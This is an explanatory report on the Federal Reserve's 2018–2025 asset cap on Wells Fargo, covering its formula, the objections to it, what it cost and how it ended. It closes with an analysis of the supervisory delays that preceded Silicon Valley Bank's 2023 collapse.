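The Fed tests the cap at the end of each quarter. It takes the company's average assets for the quarter just ended and for the quarter before, averages the two, and compares the result with a fixed amount:

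(average assets this quarter + average assets last quarter) ÷ 2 ≤ total assets on December 31, 2017

The right-hand side is $1,951.757 billion, according to Wells Fargo's second-quarter 2018 earnings release, *Diluted EPS of $0.98 included net discrete income tax expense* (2018). The first test fell on June 30, 2018, because the order began testing with the first full quarter after its date. The table applies the formula to the company's actual averages for that test and to two invented pairs of quarters. The actual averages come from the earnings release and should be close to those in the company's regulatory filing.

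| Pair of quarters | Earlier quarter's average ($ billion) | Later quarter's average ($ billion) | Two-quarter average ($ billion) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second quarters of 2018 (actual) | 1,915.9 | 1,884.9 | 1,900.4 | Complies, with $51.4 billion to spare |
| Invented pair with one high quarter | 1,930.0 | 1,970.0 | 1,950.0 | Complies, with $1.8 billion to spare |
| Invented pair that starts higher | 1,945.0 | 1,970.0 | 1,957.5 | Breaches the cap by $5.7 billion |

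In both invented pairs, the bank's assets are above the cap in the later quarter. The bank complies in one pair because its assets were far enough below the cap in the preceding quarter. It must then offset the high quarter, so after a quarter at $1,970 billion, its assets can average no more than $1,933.5 billion in the next one.

Averaging matters because a large bank doesn't fully control its size from day to day. Suppose a corporate customer deposits $5 billion on June 29 and withdraws it on July 1. The bank's assets rise by $5 billion for two days, and a test based only on June 30 could put it in breach of the order. Under the formula, the deposit adds about $110 million to the quarter's average and half of that to the two-quarter average. Wells Fargo gave temporary fluctuations as the reason for averaging. A single-day test would also be easy to evade, since the bank could sell assets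 on June 30 and buy them back on July 1.

The fixed limit was slightly generous to Wells Fargo because it was set at the bank's assets on a single day, when they were $16.4 billion above their average for the fourth quarter of 2017. The limit also stayed the same if the bank shrank, so Wells Fargo could shrink by $50 billion and later grow back. By contrast, under the automatic growth limit for undercapitalized banks, in govinfo's *Banks and Banking*, a bank that shrinks must meet the conditions for growth before it can regain its old size.

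The formula also treated all types of assets alike, so Wells Fargo could sell securities and use the proceeds to make loans. It could also earn more fees by managing clients' investments, which did not count as its own assets. To exceed the cap, it needed written approval from the San Francisco Fed and the agreement of the Fed's head of supervision in Washington.

### How the cap could end

The order set four conditions for lifting the cap:

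1. The company submits the two plans.
2. The Fed notifies it in writing that the plans are acceptable.
3. The company adopts and carries out the plans, and completes the initial outside review to the Fed's satisfaction.
4. The Fed notifies it in writing that it has met all of these conditions.

The company could satisfy only the first condition on its own. The others depended on the Fed's judgment, and the order set no deadline for the Fed to decide.

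The list does not include the follow-up review, so the cap could end before the rest of the order did. Wells Fargo (2018) told investors this on the day of the order. The remaining requirements would stay in force until the Board of Governors ended them in writing. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025. It terminated the order on March 5, 2026, after two outside reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that this left the bank without a public consent order.

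Ending the cap first is sensible because a growth limit is costly, and a bank that has carried out its plans may need several more quarters to show that the changes last. The disadvantage is that by the time outside experts checked whether the improvements had lasted, the Fed had given up its strongest means of pressure, although it could still impose new restrictions.

The order left the decision to staff at the San Francisco Fed, who needed the agreement of the Fed's head of supervision. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected at a hearing on March 1, 2018. Jerome Powell, by then the Fed's chair, first said he intended to delegate the decision on the bank's plans. On May 10 he wrote that the Board of Governors would vote on ending the growth restriction, according to *After Push from Senator Warren, Federal Reserve Will Require Public Board Vote* (2018),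 published by Warren's office. This made the decision more visible and more political, because presidents appoint the governors and senators confirm them.

### Why the sanction was unusual

Supervisors normally restrict growth at banks in financial trouble, as Bank Director's *Fed Raises Red Flag in Wells Action* (2018) noted. Wells Fargo, however, earned $22.2 billion in 2017, and its main capital ratio in mid-2018 was 12.0 percent, above its own target. In June 2018, the Fed did not object to the company's plan to buy back up to $24.5 billion of its shares over the following year, as it would have if it had worried that the bank might run out of capital. The Fed's complaint was that directors and managers could not control a company of that size.

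The cap also had no end date, and Wells Fargo could not get it lifted just by raising a ratio. An undercapitalized bank can calculate how much new capital it needs, but Wells Fargo had to convince supervisors that its controls were good enough. That question leaves far more room for disagreement than whether a bank has enough capital.

The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explained that the order did not require Wells Fargo to stop any current activity, including taking deposits and lending to consumers. The cap was a severe measure that the Fed could actually use. Revoking the bank's charter would have hurt millions of depositors and borrowers, and no one could credibly threaten to do that over bad sales practices at a bank that size.

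A fine, unlike the asset cap, gives a bank no further reason to fix its controls quickly once it has paid. In April 2018 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $500 million each to the OCC and the CFPB over its compliance program, unneeded car insurance and mortgage fees, as BloombergQuint reported in *Wells Fargo's $1 Billion Pact Gives U.S. Power to Fire Managers* (2018). The penalties made the bank reduce its already published first-quarter profit by $800 million, to $4.7 billion for common shareholders (Wells Fargo, 2018).

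The cap looked cheaper in its first year. The bank's chief executive, Tim Sloan, estimated that it would reduce 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, less than 2 percent of the previous year's profit (Kerber, 2018, *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo*, Reuters). Even if the annual cost never rose, the cumulative cost would pass $1 billion in the third year. The annual cost would probably rise, because lost growth accumulates. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year, the cap would leave it with about $181 billion less in assets after three years. At the bank's average return on assets in 2018, that is about $2.2 billion a year in lost profit, though the extra assets might well have earned less than the average.

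Investors seem to have expected more damage than Sloan did. The shares fell 6 percent in trading after the announcement, a loss of about $18 billion based on the company's market value at the end of 2017. That is roughly fifty times Sloan's estimate for the year. Some of the drop may reflect fear of what else the Fed had found, but a drop that large would be hard to explain if investors had expected the cap to end within the year.

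Regulators can also combine the two sanctions, which complemented each other in this case. The April fines penalized the bank for past conduct, while the cap meant that each further quarter of delay in complying cost it money. In its April order, the OCC also moved closer to the Fed's approach by reserving the right to restrict the bank's business and to change its executives or directors.

### Four directors and three letters

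On the day of the order, the Fed announced that Wells Fargo would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. The order did not require these replacements, as Paul, Weiss pointed out, although Wieczner (2018) wrote in *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve* that it did. The order required only that the board plan for its own composition and fill empty roles without undue delay. The bank had already said it expected three directors to retire before its annual meeting in April, so the Fed's announcement made a partly planned turnover a public commitment.

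The Fed had formal power to remove directors but did not use it. In June 2017, Warren (2017) urged Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, to remove the twelve remaining directors who had served at any time between May 2011 and July 2015. But a case for removing an inattentive director is hard to prove, and the Fed would have faced a separate case for each director who resisted. Negotiated departures were faster, and they left no finding against any of the four departing directors, who remained free to serve at other banks.

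The Fed required every current director to sign the order, and all sixteen did. It also published three letters from Michael Gibson, its head of supervision, which Yellen described to Warren as letters of reprimand. The letters imposed no fine or ban.

Gibson (2018) told the current board in *Performance of the Wells Fargo & Company Directors* that its oversight "did not meet our supervisory expectations". From February 2014 on, managers had assured the board that they were dealing with sales abuses, but their reports generally lacked detail, concrete plans and any way to measure progress. Gibson wrote that the board should have received better plans for such an important problem.

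Two former directors received harsher letters. John Stumpf had been both chief executive and chair. In *Accountability as Chair of Wells Fargo & Company Board of Directors*, Gibson (2018) wrote that Stumpf knew of specific sales problems but did not make sure the full board received detailed reports, kept supporting the sales goals, and resisted other directors' attempts to hold executives accountable. Stephen Sanger had been the lead independent director, a role meant to give outside directors a voice when the chief executive also chairs the board. In *Accountability as Lead Independent Director of Wells Fargo & Company*, Gibson (2018) criticized Sanger because he did not appear to have pressed managers for information or started a serious inquiry, even after he learned how bad the problems were.

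Much of the detail in the letters to the board and to Stumpf came from a report that the company's independent directors had commissioned and published in April 2017. The Fed's use of that evidence was reasonable, but its heavy reliance on the company's investigation of itself is striking, because the Fed had its own access to the company's records.

### The objections in 2018

The order came out on a Friday evening, Yellen's last working day as chair. A critic could see the timing as an outgoing official settling a score or constraining her successor. The law firm Vorys, in *Bank Directors and the Wells Fargo Order* (2018), called the public disclosures unusual and troubling and complained about the "optics" of politicization.

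The voting record makes it unlikely that the order was a parting shot by Yellen. Powell, whom President Trump had chosen to succeed her, voted for it and had reportedly led the talks with the bank. Lael Brainard also voted for it. The fourth governor, Randal Quarles, abstained, reportedly because of an investment in Wells Fargo. Yellen had also raised the possibility of action months earlier, saying in July 2017 that the Fed was prepared to act against the bank's directors if an investigation justified it, according to a timeline published by KFGO. Political pressure came from both parties. In December 2017 Trump wrote on Twitter that penalties against Wells Fargo would be "if anything, substantially increased". This evidence does not rule out political influence on the order.

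A stronger complaint was that the cap would hurt people who had no part in the fake accounts, including most shareholders and the clients the bank would have to turn away. To make room for ordinary loans and deposits, Wells Fargo planned to cut deposits from financial institutions and some commercial clients, along with low-yielding trading assets. As Kerber noted, those clients could go to JPMorgan, Bank of America or Citigroup, so the cap would send business to other giant banks.

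Sloan assured customers in a letter that the order "in no way affects" the bank's ability to meet their needs. As chief executive, he had an interest in keeping customers, but the design of the cap gives his claim some support. Households could keep their accounts and take out new loans, and the bank could choose which assets to give up. The assurance was too broad, though, because the bank turned away some financial institutions. Shareholders had weaker grounds for complaint. They would also have paid for any fine against the company, they had profited while the sales strategy appeared to work, and they had elected the directors who failed to control it.

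The bank could also argue that an extraordinary sanction was disproportionate for a company that was already reforming. It had separated the roles of chair and chief executive, elected six new independent directors in 2017 and centralized its risk management. In its statement on the order, it stressed that the Fed had raised no new matters and that the action was unrelated to its financial condition.

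The best justification for the cap is that the bank's reforms had not yet been enough. The bank had still not fully corrected the problems the Fed had found earlier, and it kept disclosing further harm. In 2017 it emerged that the bank had charged hundreds of thousands of car-loan borrowers for insurance or similar products they did not need. The cap was also easier to justify because it would end once the Fed found the reforms satisfactory. If the bank was close to finishing them, as it claimed, the cap would do it little harm. This argument depends on the Fed judging the work promptly, which the order did not guarantee. *The Fed's Action Against Wells Fargo Sends a Message to Banks* (2018), a newsletter from Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported the action and cited the group's earlier advice that the bank needed "painful" changes.

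The most uncomfortable objection concerned the Fed's own record, since it had supervised the holding company throughout the scandal. In June 2017 Warren complained that the Fed had "done nothing" (Business Insider, *'The Federal Reserve has done nothing'*). That was too harsh, given the 2013 MOU, but the MOU was not public and had not worked. Gibson criticized the directors for accepting vague assurances from February 2014 on, yet the Fed itself accepted the company's plan for better risk management in December 2014. Neither the order nor the letters explain why the Fed then waited more than three years to act in public. Its delay doesn't excuse the directors, who had known of the Fed's concerns since 2013.

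## What the cap did to Wells Fargo and how it ended

The cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted from February 2, 2018, to May 30, 2025, almost seven years and four months. In early 2018 the bank's executives said they could imagine meeting the conditions by the end of that year. Fed officials did not expect the cap to last long either, according to people familiar with their thinking quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020).

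### The plans the Fed sent back

The Fed told staff of the House Financial Services Committee that Wells Fargo had asked for the September 30, 2018, deadline for the first outside review while negotiating the order. The cap could not end before that review, so an early date gave the bank a chance of an early exit. The board then pressed managers to carry out the plans by July 31. The bank's internal auditors warned that this left too little time to check whether the fixes worked, and Fed staff questioned the date twice before they had read the plans.

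The bank submitted the plans on April 3, 2018, and the Fed rejected them on May 7 as so "materially incomplete" that staff could not judge whether they were adequate. After two extensions, the bank tried again on October 31. The Fed accepted parts of this version but rejected it as a whole on March 11, 2019, citing "illogical timeframes" and many small errors, and warned that a third failure could lead to "additional actions". The bank then promised new plans by April 30, 2020, warned that it would miss that date too, and received an extension to September 2020. By then, the first outside review was two years overdue, and the bank still had no approved plans.

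Some of this delay came from haste. After the first rejection, one director wondered in an email whether the bank had "perhaps rushed the job in our zeal to clear this hurdle quickly". Tim Sloan, the chief executive, seems to have been less concerned about haste. On June 5, 2018, he asked the Fed for more time to develop a "robust response", but two days earlier he had told three directors that the team could resubmit on time. He wanted the extension partly so that the incoming chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, could read the plans first, which would "reduce the chance she will recommend any fundamental changes". He also hoped that asking for time would convince the Fed that the bank was not fixated on the cap.

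The Fed was not convinced. In January 2019 its staff noted that the bank's leaders still treated lifting the cap by the end of the year as the main goal and planned around it. That April, Norton told colleagues that "corners are being cut" in work the order required. A sanction that ends when a supervisor approves certain documents gives a bank a strong reason to produce them quickly, whether or not they are good.

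But the cap can't be the main reason the plans were bad, because Wells Fargo sent equally poor plans to agencies that had not imposed a cap. By early 2020 the bank had given the CFPB four versions of its plan for compensating customers under the 2016 order and three versions of its compliance plan, and the CFPB had approved neither plan. A CFPB regional director said the bank would often submit a "plan for a plan". *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), a rival report by the Republican minority staff of the House Financial Services Committee, used the same phrase.

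Sloan lost his job over the lack of progress, though no agency formally removed him. On March 12, 2019, he told the House committee that the bank was "in compliance" with its plans for compensating customers. OCC officials privately concluded that this was inaccurate, and the agency publicly said it was disappointed with the bank. The next day the bank disclosed that it had paid Sloan $18.4 million for 2018, including a $2 million bonus. OCC staff met the directors the same day and complained that Sloan was reluctant to hold senior executives accountable, but said the agency was not using its power to remove him. Two days later a senior Fed official asked Karen Peetz, who chaired the board's risk committee, whether it was clear that the OCC was "shortening the runway" for Sloan's succession. According to her notes, the official asked a version of this question three times.

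Sloan announced his departure on March 26 and called it his own decision. The bank's general counsel, Allen Parker, filled in until Charlie Scharf took over in October 2019. Parker had stopped giving investors a date for the end of the cap, and Scharf also refused to give one. Years later, the bank's executives thought the cap might last until at least the first quarter of 2025, according to Starling Insights' *Wells Fargo asset cap will likely extend into 2025*.

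The first two and a half years of delay were therefore largely the bank's fault. Blame for the rest is harder to assign. The bank had to carry out its plans across the whole company while working through a backlog of other orders. Banking Dive reported that regulators closed 13 consent orders between Scharf's arrival and the end of May 2025. Todd Baker, a senior fellow at Columbia University, told the outlet that a bank needs years to prove that something as "amorphous" as its culture has changed. The Fed's order removing the cap does not give the date the Fed accepted the plans, so it does not show how long the bank spent on the work and how long the Fed spent checking it.

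### What the House investigators found

The majority staff's report, published in March 2020, drew on about 330,000 pages of records from the bank, its directors and its regulators. Some show the bank trying to manage its supervisors. In April 2017 Michael Loughlin, then chief risk officer, proposed that the bank promise to give charity whatever was left of $200 million meant for customers, but only after the OCC and the CFPB had released the bank from the 2016 orders. "Put the onus back on them," he wrote to Sloan.

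In 2017 the OCC also discovered that the bank had a policy of using attorney-client privilege, the confidentiality of legal advice, to withhold information from regulators and even from its own board. The bank then dropped the policy, but it still refused to give some board minutes and some of Sloan's emails to Grant Thornton, the consultant reviewing its sales practices under the 2016 orders. The missing records limited what Grant Thornton could tell supervisors about root causes.

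The directors were supposed to make managers comply, but several did not want to. In November 2017 Elizabeth Duke, who became chair of the board two months later, asked the CFPB why it was writing to her "rather than the department manager". In April 2018 Peetz phoned the OCC about a draft press release that mentioned the agency's power to replace the bank's executives. She suggested a side letter or a call with the comptroller instead. OCC staff replied that they had included the language partly because of Sloan.

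The bank also had a private channel to the CFPB. Parker understood from Eric Blankenstein, a political appointee there, that the agency would resolve seven outstanding matters without public action. In July 2019 career officials told the bank that the CFPB had made no such decision. Examiners' warnings lose much of their force if a bank can get a gentler answer from the examiners' political superiors.

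The records also reflect poorly on the supervisors. In July 2018 the OCC warned the bank that slow progress could bring further action, and a year later its examiners found "minimal change" in the bank's enforcement actions. The majority staff called the warning empty. They also noted that the Fed had rejected the second set of plans one day before Sloan was due to testify. They wanted Congress to force regulators to use their stronger powers. Joseph Otting, then comptroller, responded that the OCC would use "every tool available" and that the new chief executive's focus on regulatory matters was encouraging, according to RegReport's *House Financial Services report faults regulators, Wells Fargo for poor response* (2020).

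This was a partisan report, and the staff who wrote it chose which emails to print. The Republican staff had much of the same material, though, and agreed that the plans were poor and the board too passive. The two sides disagreed about the cause. Maxine Waters, the committee's Democratic chair, had long argued that Wells Fargo was "too big to manage", while the Republicans called it "grossly mismanaged" and said other banks of its size had better controls. If the Republicans were right, limiting the bank's size helped only by putting pressure on the people who could fix the underlying problem. One of the bank's compliance executives told Fed staff in May 2019 that if he were chief executive, he would not let the company take on any new customers. The cap did not prevent this, because it limited the bank's assets and not its number of customers.

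### The exception for pandemic loans

In the spring of 2020, companies hit by the pandemic borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars from banks within weeks. Wells Fargo's loan book grew rapidly, and it had to sell other assets quickly to stay under the cap, according to International Business Times' *Wells Fargo Forced To Unload Numerous Assets During Spring*. It also struggled to meet corporate clients' demand for financing and turned away some deposits.

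Congress had meanwhile created the Paycheck Protection Program, under which banks made $350 billion in loans to help small businesses keep paying their workers. Wells Fargo limited its own lending under the program to $10 billion. On April 5 the bank announced that it had reached this limit, which it blamed on the asset cap, Price reported for Reuters. It had at first reserved the money for non-profits and businesses with fewer than 50 employees. Banking Exchange's *Fed Relaxes Wells Fargo Restrictions to Boost PPP* reports that more than 170,000 customers expressed interest in the first two days. An even split of the $10 billion would have given each of them about $59,000.

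On April 8 the Fed stopped counting these loans and loans under its own forthcoming Main Street Lending Program toward the cap. In return, the bank had to pass its benefits from both programs to the Treasury or to non-profits that supported small businesses. The exception would last as long as the programs did. The Federal Reserve (2020) left the rest of the 2018 order unchanged.

The cap had never prohibited this lending, and $10 billion was only about half a percent of the bank's permitted size, so Wells Fargo could have made room for more loans by selling other assets. But a panic is a bad time to sell, and a bank close to its cap will probably favor its most valuable clients over a restaurant that needs $59,000. The cap may therefore have kept loans from small businesses that had nothing to do with the fake accounts.

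The Fed handled this well once the problem was obvious. It exempted one kind of loan and took away the profit from those loans, so the bank gained little beyond goodwill. The Fed could have written the exemption into the order in 2018, since a limit on a large lender's size is bound to hurt most when many customers need to borrow at once. The exemption did not directly help companies that needed ordinary loans.

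### What the cap cost

Wells Fargo's assets barely changed between the end of 2017 and March 2025, while those of every other large US bank grew by 18.5 to 141.8 percent. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast as the slowest of these rivals, it would have ended the period with about $361 billion more in assets. These figures come from a Risk.net analysis, *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

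Bloomberg estimated in August 2020 that the cap had already cost the bank about $4 billion in profit. It assumed that without the cap, Wells Fargo's assets would have grown as fast as its competitors' and been as profitable. Sloan's 2018 forecast of $300 million to $400 million a year implied at most $1 billion over the same two and a half years. Bloomberg's estimate leaves out what the bank spent on overhauling its controls and any clients it lost for good. InvestmentNews noted that the estimate could also be too high, because the bank might have grown more slowly than its peers or earned less on the extra assets.

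The same reasoning gives a rough figure for the whole period. If the gap had widened steadily to $361 billion by March 2025 and the missing assets would have earned 1 percent a year, the average gap would be about $180 billion and the forgone profit about $1.8 billion a year, or about $13 billion in total. By comparison, the bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle the criminal and civil investigations into its sales practices. The $13 billion is only an illustration, and it falls by half if the missing assets would have earned half a percent.

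Deposits show the effect more directly. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reports that the bank pushed out $15 billion in deposits from financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018 in response to the cap. Capital Brief's *Wells Fargo shares rise as US Fed lifts growth cap* cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that the bank might have added $400 billion in deposits between 2019 and 2024 if it had grown them at the national rate.

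A 2024 study co-written by Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, found that Wells Fargo lost 2.2 percent of all US bank deposits because of the cap, as Muccigrosso (2025) reported in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*. The bank kept its household and small customers but gave up larger corporate and commercial deposits, many of which went to regional banks. So Sloan was mostly right to assure ordinary customers in 2018 that the cap would not affect them. The study's title refers to "bank fragility", and the move to smaller banks may have added to it, because large corporate deposits mostly exceed the FDIC insurance limit and their owners have good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

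Critics also argued that the cap made Wells Fargo riskier. Chris Kotowski, an analyst at Oppenheimer, called it "an absurd penalty" because it counted all assets alike. A bank under such a limit sheds the assets that earn least, which also tend to be the safest. Early evidence supports this argument. Risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent of Wells Fargo's total assets during 2018, while the ratio fell at other large banks, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. But the rise was small, and the bank's risk-weighted assets fell in dollar terms. Over the full seven years, the ratio lagged behind its rivals', so the cap does not seem to have pushed the bank steadily into riskier business.

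### How much of this was the cap's doing

Wells Fargo had other troubles that could also explain its slow growth. It lost its place as the largest US mortgage lender to Quicken Loans in 2017, before the cap, according to Inman's *Wells Fargo Free To Grow Again After Fed Lifts $1.95T Asset Cap* (2025). The cap and other regulatory problems together led to its later retreat from mortgages. The bank's market value fell by more than $200 billion between the start of the cap and August 2020, but much of that loss came in 2020, when the pandemic was hurting the economy.

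The cap also did not always constrain Wells Fargo. When the bank had been under it for more than five years, Scharf told investors that it was "not a material limitation" at the time because demand for loans was weak. "It has been and it will be again," he added, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. In 2025 Keith Horowitz, an analyst at Citigroup, thought weak demand was holding back new business more than the cap was, and he expected no sudden increase in loans once the cap ended, National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo* reported.

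The bank's growth after the cap was lifted is the best evidence that the cap had held it back. Its assets grew by $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and passed $2 trillion for the first time, according to *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. In the fourth quarter they rose by another $85.7 billion to $2.15 trillion, the fastest growth among the eight largest and most interconnected US banks, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*. The bank grew by about 8.5 percent in six months, after seven years of almost no growth, under the same chief executive. Horowitz was too cautious about lending, since loans rose by nearly 7 percent between June and the end of the year, according to Finviz's *Can Wells Fargo Turn Regulatory Relief Into Sustainable Growth?*.

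The comparison isn't perfect, because regulators had also closed seven other orders against the bank earlier in 2025. Much of the first quarter's growth was in securities, trading assets and short-term lending to other banks, which usually earn thinner margins than ordinary loans. If the cap had kept out these kinds of assets, estimates of lost profit based on average returns are too high.

Management matters most when judging the bank's profits. Baker observed that Wells Fargo earned a competitive return on its shareholders' money under the cap by moving toward businesses that need less capital. He thought the restrictions had "probably made Wells a better, and more efficient, bank". New managers might have made some of those changes without the cap, but it left them much less choice because they could not simply add assets.

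### What happened to the executives

John Stumpf resigned as chief executive in 2016 and gave back tens of millions of dollars in pay. The authorities later banned him from banking, according to McGraw Hill's *After the Scandal* (2025). In January 2020 the OCC fined Loughlin $1.25 million for misconduct that had allowed the illegal sales practices to continue, and on the same day announced charges against five other former senior executives. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, later received probation in a criminal case.

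These penalties were for the original scandal. Most of the leaders who mishandled the cleanup simply left. Sloan kept his job for more than a year after the cap began and received a bonus for the year in which the Fed first rejected his plans. Duke and James Quigley, who chaired the board of the company's main bank, resigned after the House majority staff published its report in March 2020. They wanted to "avoid distraction", according to a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives.

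Senior executives therefore faced much less personal risk for failing to comply with an order than for having presided over the misconduct that led to it. The cap did little to change that, since shareholders bore most of its cost. The bank's directors did make some of their 2019 share awards to executives depend on acceptable progress under the orders. When Duke drafted the public description of this condition, Sloan asked her to delete "substantial" from a phrase about the remaining work, in case readers concluded that the cap would not end soon.

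### The removal and the argument over it

The Fed's governors voted unanimously on May 30, 2025, to remove the cap and announced the decision on June 3. They acted on the recommendation of the San Francisco Fed and the Fed's head of supervision, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent*. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had reviewed the bank's work and the outside assessments, and made its own assessment of governance and risk management across the company. Wells Fargo gave each full-time employee a $2,000 award. The rest of the 2018 order stayed in force until March 5, 2026.

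Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had been its vice chair for supervision until that February, credited the result to "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision". The record fits this fairly well. In 2018 and 2019 the bank was under strict supervision, including the cap, but it had weak leadership and a passive board, and it made little progress. Because delay was costly, the cap gave the directors a reason to find a chief executive whom supervisors would trust, but it did not produce reform on its own. The OCC said in March 2019 that the "vast majority of progress" seemed to come only after repeated pressure from regulators. Hearings in Congress and the other agencies' orders added to that pressure, and nobody can say how quickly the bank would have changed without the cap.

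Some observers thought the cap had lasted far too long. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, said in 2020 that a one-year cap would have been merely painful, but that after two and a half years it "begins to look very draconian". The complaint is weak for those first years, when the bank had not submitted acceptable plans, but stronger for the later years, because the order set no deadline for the Fed to judge the bank's work.

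Senator Elizabeth Warren thought the Fed had acted too soon and called the removal an "outrageous giveaway". Her main evidence was that the OCC had acted against the bank over its money laundering controls in September 2024, less than nine months before the vote. Warren (2024) had raised the same point with the Fed that November, when she heard that the bank was asking for relief. The objection has some force, because the order covered compliance across the whole company, which includes controls against money laundering. But the Fed had promised to lift the cap when the bank met specific conditions, and the bank would have had less reason to meet those conditions if the Fed had kept the cap until every other agency was satisfied. Warren also cited whistleblowers who warned that old sales practices were coming back, which would be far more damaging if true.

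Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the evidence is confidential. The removal order mentions "numerous supervisory activities" without describing any. Warren asked the Fed to give the Senate Banking Committee its examination reports on the bank for the previous five years. The two-paragraph Federal Reserve statement that ended the rest of the order in March 2026 gave no details of what the reviewers had found.

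## Silicon Valley Bank: escalation that came too late

Wells Fargo could spend seven years repairing its controls because it was never close to failing. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology companies, collapsed on March 10, 2023, just over nine months after examiners told its board that its risk management was ineffective. The Fed, which supervised both the bank and its holding company, had found dozens of faults but had taken no enforcement action over them.

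### How the bank failed

The bank's customers were mostly young technology and life science companies and their investors. Venture capital was plentiful between 2019 and 2021, so these customers deposited large sums and the bank tripled in size. Most of the money was above the FDIC's insurance limit. The bank put much of it into long-dated bonds while interest rates were very low. Rates rose in 2022 and the bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 76 cents on the dollar once new bonds pay 4.5 percent. Customers were also withdrawing cash to run their businesses. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, according to the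 Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure. Together, the two amounts were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of March 10.

### Thirty-one open findings

Outsiders know far more about this case than about the end of the Wells Fargo cap, because the Fed published many of its confidential letters to Silicon Valley Bank along with its review in April 2023. Fed staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in about six weeks. They acknowledged in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they had the benefit of hindsight.

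When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. Twelve were MRIAs, the Fed's more urgent type of finding, and 19 were MRAs. The Federal Reserve lists them all, and they break down by subject as follows:

- 13 on information technology and data security
- 6 on liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it
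- 3 on lending
- 3 on the board, the risk management program and the internal auditors
- 2 on outside vendors
- 2 on controls against money laundering and sanctions violations
- 1 on trust services
- 1 on interest-rate risk

The oldest finding dated from June 2019, and seven were more than two years old. Slow repairs were common at other banks too. GAO later estimated that about 28 percent of the Fed's findings stayed open for more than two years. Silicon Valley Bank stood out for how many findings it had and how quickly it received new ones, including ten in roughly its last five months.

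| Date | The bank | Its supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Begins the growth that triples its size by the end of 2021 | Rate it satisfactory overall and strong on liquidity |
| 2020 | Keeps growing rapidly | Spend over 40 percent fewer scheduled hours on it than in 2017 |
| February 2021 | Reaches about $100 billion in assets | Begin moving it to the group for large banks; issue four findings on technology, data and vendors |
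| May 2021 | Keeps growing | Again rate it satisfactory overall and strong on liquidity |
| November 2021 | Nears three times its 2019 size | Issue six liquidity findings; put off a downgrade |
| May 2022 | Is losing deposits | Issue three MRIAs on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July and August 2022 | Falls short in its own liquidity stress tests | Downgrade it for the first time since at least 2017; start work on an MOU |
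| November 2022 | Expects its interest income to fall | Issue the one finding on interest-rate risk; plan another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Has lost $49 billion of client funds since January | Warn senior Fed officials that liquidity is its greatest exposure in a recession |
| March 10, 2023 | Fails with about $212 billion in assets | Still have the MOU in draft |

The Fed's guidance ties enforcement to ratings, generally reserving informal actions, such as a memorandum of understanding, for banks with an overall CAMELS rating of 3 and formal actions for banks rated 4 or 5. Silicon Valley Bank kept its overall rating of 2 until August 17, 2022, when the Fed lowered its overall and management ratings to 3 and its liquidity rating from 1 to 2. The Fed also rated the holding company's governance "Deficient-1", which creates a presumption that an informal action will follow. The holding company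 still got the top rating for capital that August and again in October, so the automatic restrictions for banks short of capital never applied.

### Why supervisors waited

The Fed sorts banks into groups by size, and the group for large banks gets more examiners and stricter standards. In July 2018, after a law loosened the rules for midsize banks, the Board of Governors raised the threshold for this group from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. The reviewers estimated that the change delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Examiners could have prepared as the bank approached the new threshold, but they held back because officials in Washington worried that they would impose large-bank standards early.

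Nobody planned Silicon Valley Bank's move between supervisory groups. The bank formally changed groups in February 2021, but the regional team stayed on until July to finish the bank's annual ratings. About eight people had covered the bank before the move. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which also oversaw Wells Fargo, asked for a team of 20, and 15 were in place at the end of 2022. Because examinations had been paused during the pandemic, the new team had even less information about the bank.

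The new team also inherited a flattering rating. In October and November 2021 it considered rating the bank's governance deficient. After discussions with staff in San Francisco and Washington, it decided it did not yet have the evidence to overturn a rating only a few months old, and Board staff let it postpone the ratings for six months. This caution was understandable because a supervisor who reverses a rating without new examination work can look arbitrary. But the old rating rested on examinations from the fall of 2020, when the bank was much smaller.

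After the downgrade, the MOU took even longer. Supervisors and lawyers in Washington, the San Francisco Fed and the California regulator all had input on the draft. They also considered whether to wait for upcoming examinations that might add to it. When the bank failed, the Fed had spent more than seven months on the document, which was due to go back to California for another review. The examination of governance had begun by the end of March 2022. Under the OCC's 180-day target, the bank would have seen a proposed action by late September, more than five months before the run.

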